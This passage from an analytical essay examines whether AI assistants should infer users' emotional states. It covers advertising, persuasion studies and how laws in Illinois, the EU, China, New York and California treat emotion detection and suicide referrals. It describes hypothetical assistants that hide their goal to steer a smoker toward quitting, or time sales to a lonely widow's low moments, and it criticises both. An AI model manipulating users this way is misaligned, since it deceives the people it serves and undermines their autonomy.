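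Both companies' exclusions mainly cover subjects, so they could miss a vulnerable state like Nora's. If she asks at 3 a.m. how to cook for one person, the subject is cooking, and an ad for a dating app or a meal service could reach her without any system labeling her lonely. OpenAI's broader category of sensitive contexts might cover this case, depending on how the company applies it.

The exclusions also require the company to recognize sensitive conversations. A system that can keep ads away from distressed users could, with a small change, target them instead, so users depend on the company's policy to prevent that. Participants in Monteiro and colleagues' study were much less comfortable with advertisers using inferences about them than with ChatGPT doing so, which seems reasonable.

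### Does knowing the user make influence stronger?

These concerns would matter less if tailoring didn't work, and the best evidence that it doesn't comes from politics. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues had nearly 77,000 people in Britain talk with 19 language models about more than 700 political issues. Tailoring the arguments to the individual added less than one percentage point to the average change in opinion. Training a model to be persuasive, or telling it to fill its replies with information, made a much bigger difference.

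Other studies have found larger effects. Jiang and colleagues cite one in which GPT-4 was more persuasive in debates when it had personal information about its opponent, and another in which personalized messages outperformed generic ones. But the British experiments were much larger and give good reason to doubt that an assistant can talk anyone into anything once it has a profile of them.

It is less clear that the finding applies to emotional states. Political tailoring mostly uses stable facts, such as a person's age, party and views, whereas the second assistant's advantage over Nora was timing. People may also defend a political opinion more firmly than a decision to spend $20, and the spending decision is over once they make it, even if they feel differently the next day.

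A small average effect can also hide a large effect on a few people. If tailoring moved 2% of people by 20 points and had no effect on anyone else, the average effect would be 0.4 points. Hackenburg and colleagues' result is compatible with that, and the 2024 experiment showed that a model can learn to look for such a minority.

On the other hand, "one more thing" worked on people in general, and it worked about as well after five minutes of conversation as after 15, so the chatbot didn't need to know the user. A company that wanted to keep people talking might gain little from studying their moods if a simple trick works on nearly everyone.

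*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) describes experiments on public policy, finance and health in the United States, Britain and India. Jiang and colleagues report that the experiments covered 10,101 participants and that how often a model used manipulative tactics did not reliably predict how well it influenced people. *Autonomy and online manipulation* makes a related criticism of Susser and colleagues, arguing that researchers have to test whether manipulative technology reduces people's autonomy rather than assume it does.

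Nobody has yet shown that selling to people when they feel low works better than selling at other times. Researchers could test this by making the same honest offer at random moments, then comparing how often people bought it when low and when calm, and how often they regretted it a month later. Companies that sell subscriptions probably already have the data for a rough comparison.

Premise 6 would fail for a system that tried the tactic, even if the tactic didn't work. Nora would keep her $20, but the assistant would still have been looking for her worst moment.

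### Steering someone toward quitting

A harder case is a system that pushes people toward something good for them that they didn't ask for. Suppose Omar asks whether his new pills cause nausea. The assistant's designers want smokers to quit, so after answering, it asks how his smoking affects his mornings. It asks more when he mentions his cough but changes the subject when he says that smoking calms him down. After ten minutes he is talking about a quit date and thinks it was his own idea.

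The assistant got Omar to think about reasons he really has, so it didn't bypass his reason, and it may not have exploited a weakness. But it hid its goal, like the friends who posted articles about calories, and it let him consider only one side of the question. Susser and colleagues would probably call this manipulation, even if it adds ten years to Omar's life.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses an example that seems to support the designers. A woman has decided to leave an abusive partner but is tempted to return, and a friend manipulates her into staying away. The manipulation arguably supports her autonomy because it helps her keep to her own decision, though helping her honestly would still have been better. The same argument would fit a smoker who had decided to quit and was wavering. But Omar hasn't made that decision, so the designers have to rely on their own view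 of what is good for him.

Designers who hide the adaptation from users could point out that smoking kills people, and that an open approach might persuade fewer smokers to stop. Many philosophers accept that a large enough benefit can justify some manipulation. But the designers would need evidence that the hidden approach works much better than the open one, and there is no such evidence here. The hidden approach would also work just as well for goals that users don't share, and users couldn't tell which kind of goal it was serving.

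An assistant can still bring up smoking before anyone asks. Doctors do it all the time, and an open recommendation leaves the patient free to argue. The assistant could answer the question about nausea and then say, "I think quitting would do you a lot of good. Do you want to talk about it?" If Omar agrees, it can ask about his cough, and it should listen when he says that cigarettes calm him down, since he will need another way to stay calm. If he says no, he still has his answer about the pills.

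## Laws that forbid inferring a user's state and laws that require it

Some governments now regulate these practices, and they seem to disagree about whether software should infer how people feel. Illinois forbids therapists from letting AI "detect emotions or mental states." New York requires companion apps to try to detect suicidal thoughts, and China requires them to step in when a user is in extreme distress.

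Suppose a user named Petra talks to a companion app most evenings. One night she complains about her rejected job applications and then writes, "I can't see the point any more." She may mean the point of applying for jobs or of living. The company's legal duties at that moment depend on where she lives and what kind of service the app is.

### Therapists in Illinois

Illinois's *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act* took effect on August 1, 2025. Its clause on detecting emotions applies only to licensed professionals such as psychologists, social workers and counselors, and the act's definition of these professionals excludes physicians. A psychologist may not use software to look for signs of depression in her clients' messages, but she may use it to prepare her notes. If the software works from a recording or transcript of the session, the client must first agree in writing.

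Under the act, accepting general terms of use that mention AI among other things doesn't count as agreement, so what Alice did when she opened her account would not qualify.

The clause has no exception for emergencies. Read literally, it would stop the psychologist from using a program that flags suicidal messages between appointments, which could be one of the better uses of such software.

An Illinois act bars anyone, including software companies, from offering therapy to the public, through AI or otherwise, unless a licensed professional conducts it. Each violation can cost up to $10,000. The act defines therapy broadly, as services to diagnose, treat or improve someone's mental or behavioral health. A chatbot that assigned drinkers to a stage of recovery and advertised treatment for that stage would probably break this rule, even if it identified the stage accurately. The act exempts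 self-help materials that don't claim to offer therapy.

Petra's app is probably legal in Illinois if it offers company rather than treatment. In that case, the act does not prohibit it from inferring that she is in distress.

### What counts as emotion recognition in Europe

The European Union's AI Act bans systems that infer people's emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons. The ban wouldn't affect an app that Petra uses privately at home. But if her employer provides the app as a staff benefit, it matters whether drawing conclusions from her messages counts as inferring her emotions.

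The Act defines an emotion recognition system as one that works from biometric data, meaning data about a person's body or physical behavior, such as their face, voice or gait. The ban, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, covers "AI systems to infer emotions" and doesn't use the defined term or mention biometric data.

The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices established by Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2025) apply the narrower definition to the ban, for consistency with the Act's other rules. On this reading, the ban covers inferring emotions from the way someone types but not from the content of what they write. Petra's employer could not use software that judged her mood from the rhythm of her keystrokes, but could use software that judged it from the sentence "I can't see the point any more", even though the sentence probably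 reveals much more.

Companies shouldn't rely on this too heavily. The Commission's example of text analysis is a system that assesses the tone of an article, which is very different from analyzing an employee's late-night messages. The guidelines are also not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the ban means.

If the staff app had a voice mode designed to detect sadness in Petra's voice, the ban would apply, because the app would be inferring emotions from biometric data. The medical exception wouldn't apply, because the Commission says it doesn't cover systems designed to detect burnout or depression at work. The ban wouldn't cover the same feature in an app she had chosen herself, but the Act would class it as high-risk, which brings extra obligations.

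### Europe's bans on manipulation

Two other bans in the Act apply to text as well as voice. Both have been in force since February 2, 2025, according to *Prohibited practices*, a page by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur.

The first rule covers subliminal techniques and purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones, if they appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision and lead them to a choice they would not otherwise have made. The second covers exploiting someone's vulnerability due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation, with the aim or effect of distorting their behavior. Both rules require that the result cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to, but a company can break either one without meaning to.

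Under these conditions, neither ban would probably cover the assistant that offered the widowed Nora a $20 plan on a lonely night. Loneliness isn't on the second ban's list. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* points out that the first ban can cover other vulnerabilities, but $20 a month is unlikely to be significant harm. The Commission considers how severe and lasting the harm is, how many people it affects, how vulnerable they are and whether small harms add up, so a company that did this to a million widows might be at greater legal risk. Consumer and data protection law could also apply, even if the harm falls below the bans' threshold.

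The Commission's examples of banned systems are more extreme. One is a companion app that makes users emotionally dependent and may lead to suicidal behavior. Another is a wellness chatbot that pushes vulnerable users to exercise without rest or water, causing a heart attack. The chatbot's maker would be liable even if it only meant to improve users' health, unless it had taken suitable steps to prevent the harm. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, according to eucrim's *Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*.

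The Commission allows some adaptation to a user's inferred state. The Future of Privacy Forum cites the Commission's example of a music service that detects listeners' moods and recommends songs to match, while avoiding too many depressing ones. The Commission allows this because it isn't likely to do significant harm.

### Health information the user never stated

European privacy law is a bigger obstacle to inferring someone's stage from text. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) forbids companies from processing data about a person's health, including mental health, unless an exception applies. The most obvious exception for a chatbot company is explicit consent.

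This rule can apply even if the user never mentions an illness. In 2022, the Court of Justice ruled that information can be sensitive even if it reveals a sensitive fact only indirectly. The case came from Lithuania, where a published declaration of interests could reveal a person's sexual orientation by naming their partner. In a 2023 case about Meta, Facebook's owner, the court added that the rule applies whether or not the information is correct, and whether or not the company was trying to obtain it. In 2024, it held that an online order for pharmacy medicines is health data even though the customer may be buying them for someone else.

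On this reasoning, a note that Petra is a possible suicide risk would be health data, even if she was only tired of writing cover letters. So would a label that placed a user in early recovery from alcoholism. Calling the label a guess would not change this, because the pharmacy order was also uncertain evidence.

The GDPR has an exception for protecting someone's life, but for health data it applies only when the person is physically or legally unable to consent. Petra is typing, which suggests she can consent, so the company probably can't rely on this exception. Without her explicit consent, it would need another basis, such as a national law that allows this kind of processing in the public interest.

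It is less clear how the rule applies to an assistant that becomes gentler for one reply and stores nothing except the chat. The company already needs a legal basis for handling whatever users disclose about their health, and that basis might cover the reply. Storing a label for the user's state and reusing it later is much harder to defend.

The GDPR also requires fairness. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, that rules out processing that is unexpected, misleading or unjustifiably detrimental to the person. Softening Alice's feedback because of an old sick-leave email might well be all three. She would have a right to see the data about her and have mistakes corrected, but she might not know there was anything to check.

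### China's rules for companion apps

China came closest to requiring the practice outright. The Cyberspace Administration of China's December 2025 draft, *国家互联网信息办公室关于《人工智能拟人化互动服务管理暂行办法(征求意见稿)》公开征求意见的通知*, would have required providers to assess users' emotions and their dependence on the product. If a user explicitly said they were going to attempt suicide, a human would have had to take over the conversation.

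Neither requirement appears in those terms in the final rules, which the authorities issued in April 2026. They took effect on July 15, according to Economic Information Daily's *New Regulations on the Administration of Anthropomorphic AI Interaction Services Take Effect* (2026). A Japanese law firm's translation, the Cyberspace Administration of China's *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026), sets out what providers must do instead:

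- If they find that a user is having extreme mood swings, they must promptly generate calming content and encourage the user to seek help.
- If a user is clearly in a life-threatening situation, such as attempting suicide, or is suffering a major financial loss, they must intervene and contact the user's guardian or emergency contact.
- If a user shows signs of excessive dependence, they must display a prominent reminder that the content comes from AI.

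The change from the draft is smaller than it looks, because a provider can't fulfill these duties without inferring how the user is feeling. It may still matter in practice, since the draft's wording suggested that providers should assess every user continuously, whereas these duties begin when the provider discovers a problem. Providers must still look for problems, because they have to identify risks promptly and their official safety assessments have to cover how they recognize users in extreme situations.

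The rules also restrict how a provider can use what it knows about users. It may not flatter them into emotional dependence or psychologically manipulate them into unreasonable decisions that harm their interests. The manipulation rule doesn't require the harm to be "significant", so Nora would have a better case in China than in Europe. When a user asks to leave, the app must stop promptly and may not continue the conversation to keep them there. Saying "Before you go, I want to say one more thing" would probably break that rule.

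The emergency contact requirement is more troubling. ChatGPT users can choose whether to name a contact, but under the Chinese rules providers must require users in general to give information such as a guardian or emergency contact. The draft required this at registration only for minors and older people. The final rules also don't require a person to check the conversation before the provider contacts someone. The requirement that the danger be clear should prevent some false alarms, but users may still confide less.

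These rules apply only to services that simulate a human personality and offer continuing emotional interaction. They exclude customer service, work assistants, question answering and education, unless those services provide such interaction. According to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026), the rules are unlikely to apply to providers outside China, and the largest fine, for violations that endanger people's lives or health and lead to harm, is about $30,000. That is trivial for a large company, but the authorities can also order a service to stop.

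董 and 汪 (2026), in *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现*, criticize the rules for using a single criterion to decide which users are vulnerable, and propose that they also take mental state into account. The current special protections are for minors and older people. Age is fairly simple to ask about and changes predictably. Sorting users by mental state would depend on inferences that models still make unreliably, and the result could be out of date within a week.

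### Suicidal thoughts in New York and California

American laws on companion apps require much less. New York's law, in force since November 2025, requires a companion app to make "reasonable efforts" to detect suicidal thoughts or self-harm that a user expresses, and to refer that user to a crisis service such as 988 (New York State Senate, *Prohibitions and requirements*, 2025).

The California Legislature's *Companion chatbots* (2025), or SB 243, has been in force since January 2026. It requires operators to have a protocol for preventing suicide and self-harm content, publish its details, and refer users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service. From July 2027, operators must also report each year how many referrals they made. That number won't show how many of the referred users were in danger or how many others in danger the app missed.

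California also requires "evidence-based methods for measuring suicidal ideation", but the Daily Journal's *SB 243 new safety rules for AI companion chatbots* notes that the law gives no guidance on them. Clinicians usually measure suicidal thoughts by asking standard questions. A company could perhaps do the same, or argue that a well-tested classifier is enough.

Anyone injured because an operator broke California's law can sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. The law does not penalize unnecessary referrals, so operators have a reason to flag too many people. However, a false alarm only shows someone a hotline number.

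The two states' laws cover different products. The New York State Senate's *Definitions* (2025) limits the law to systems designed to simulate a human relationship by remembering past sessions, asking unprompted questions about emotions and keeping up a dialogue about personal matters. California's law covers any chatbot that gives humanlike responses and can meet a user's social needs, except bots used only for purposes such as customer service. A general assistant like ChatGPT could plausibly fall under California's law but not New York's.

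New York's definition of emotion recognition explicitly includes text, unlike the European one. But the law uses the term only to describe technology an AI companion might contain, so it neither bans nor requires inferring users' moods.

A second California law, AB 489, bars developers from implying that a licensed health professional is behind an AI's output, according to Epstein Becker Green's *Novel AI Laws Target Companion AI and Mental Health*. Petra's companion therefore can't pose as her psychologist, though it can still give her a crisis number.

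In *价值嵌入与程序防御*, 辛 (2026) argues that the two American laws leave the relationship with the AI to the user's choice and intervene only in extreme cases such as suicide, while the Chinese draft treats users as vulnerable and regulates the relationship itself. That fits these laws well, though Illinois doesn't leave people free to choose an AI therapist.

### One message, five answers

The table assumes that Petra is an adult using a companion app at home.

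| Where Petra lives | What the company has to do about her message |
|---|---|
| Illinois | The therapy act doesn't require a response. The app may infer that she is distressed, but it may not offer her therapy. |
| European Union | The AI Act allows it to infer distress from her words, but not to exploit that distress in a significantly harmful way. A label about her mental health probably needs her explicit consent. |
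| China | If she seems to be in extreme distress, the app must calm her and encourage her to seek help. If she is clearly in danger of suicide, the company must also intervene and alert her contact. |
| California | If the message expresses suicidal thoughts, the app must refer her to a crisis service. |
| New York | The app must make reasonable efforts to detect suicidal thoughts, and refer her if she is expressing them. |

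None of these laws specifies whether "I can't see the point any more" counts as expressing suicidal thoughts. A cautious company in New York or California would show her a crisis number immediately, while one in China could call her mother when she is only discouraged about some rejected job applications.

In all five places, the app could ask, "Do you mean the applications, or are you thinking about ending your life?" The answer would help the company decide which duties apply. The GDPR would still apply, because a stated health problem is also health data, but Petra would at least know what she had told the app.

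### Where the duties really conflict

The Illinois act limits what therapists may delegate to software, while New York's law governs how companion apps respond to suicidal users, so the two are compatible. A company could run the same companion app with the same suicide detector in both states, provided the app didn't offer therapy. The Illinois act would forbid a psychologist from having the app counsel her clients, whether or not it detected anything about their state.

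Chinese and European law are harder to reconcile in a single product. The Chinese duty to alert a contact applies whether or not the user agrees at the time, while a company in Europe would need a legal basis for telling anyone about a user's mental health. Neither law forces a company to apply its rules worldwide, so the company can run two versions. It would run into legal trouble only if it adopted the strictest detection duty everywhere, assuming that was safest.

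The more difficult conflict is within European law. A company whose companion app ignores signs of distress may struggle to show that it took suitable steps to prevent serious harm, which matters under the AI Act if the app's techniques manipulate users. But it may need users' explicit consent under the GDPR to look for those signs, and the users in most danger might refuse. The company could still show every user a crisis number, which doesn't require labeling anyone, and remove the features that make people dependent.

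None of these laws requires a company to infer slow-moving stages, such as whether someone is ready to quit smoking or how far she has recovered from a loss. The Chinese rules on dependence come closest, but they require only a reminder. A European company couldn't justify storing such a stage by citing a duty to prevent suicide. It would have to ask the user for explicit consent, and it might as well ask her then which stage she is in instead of inferring it.
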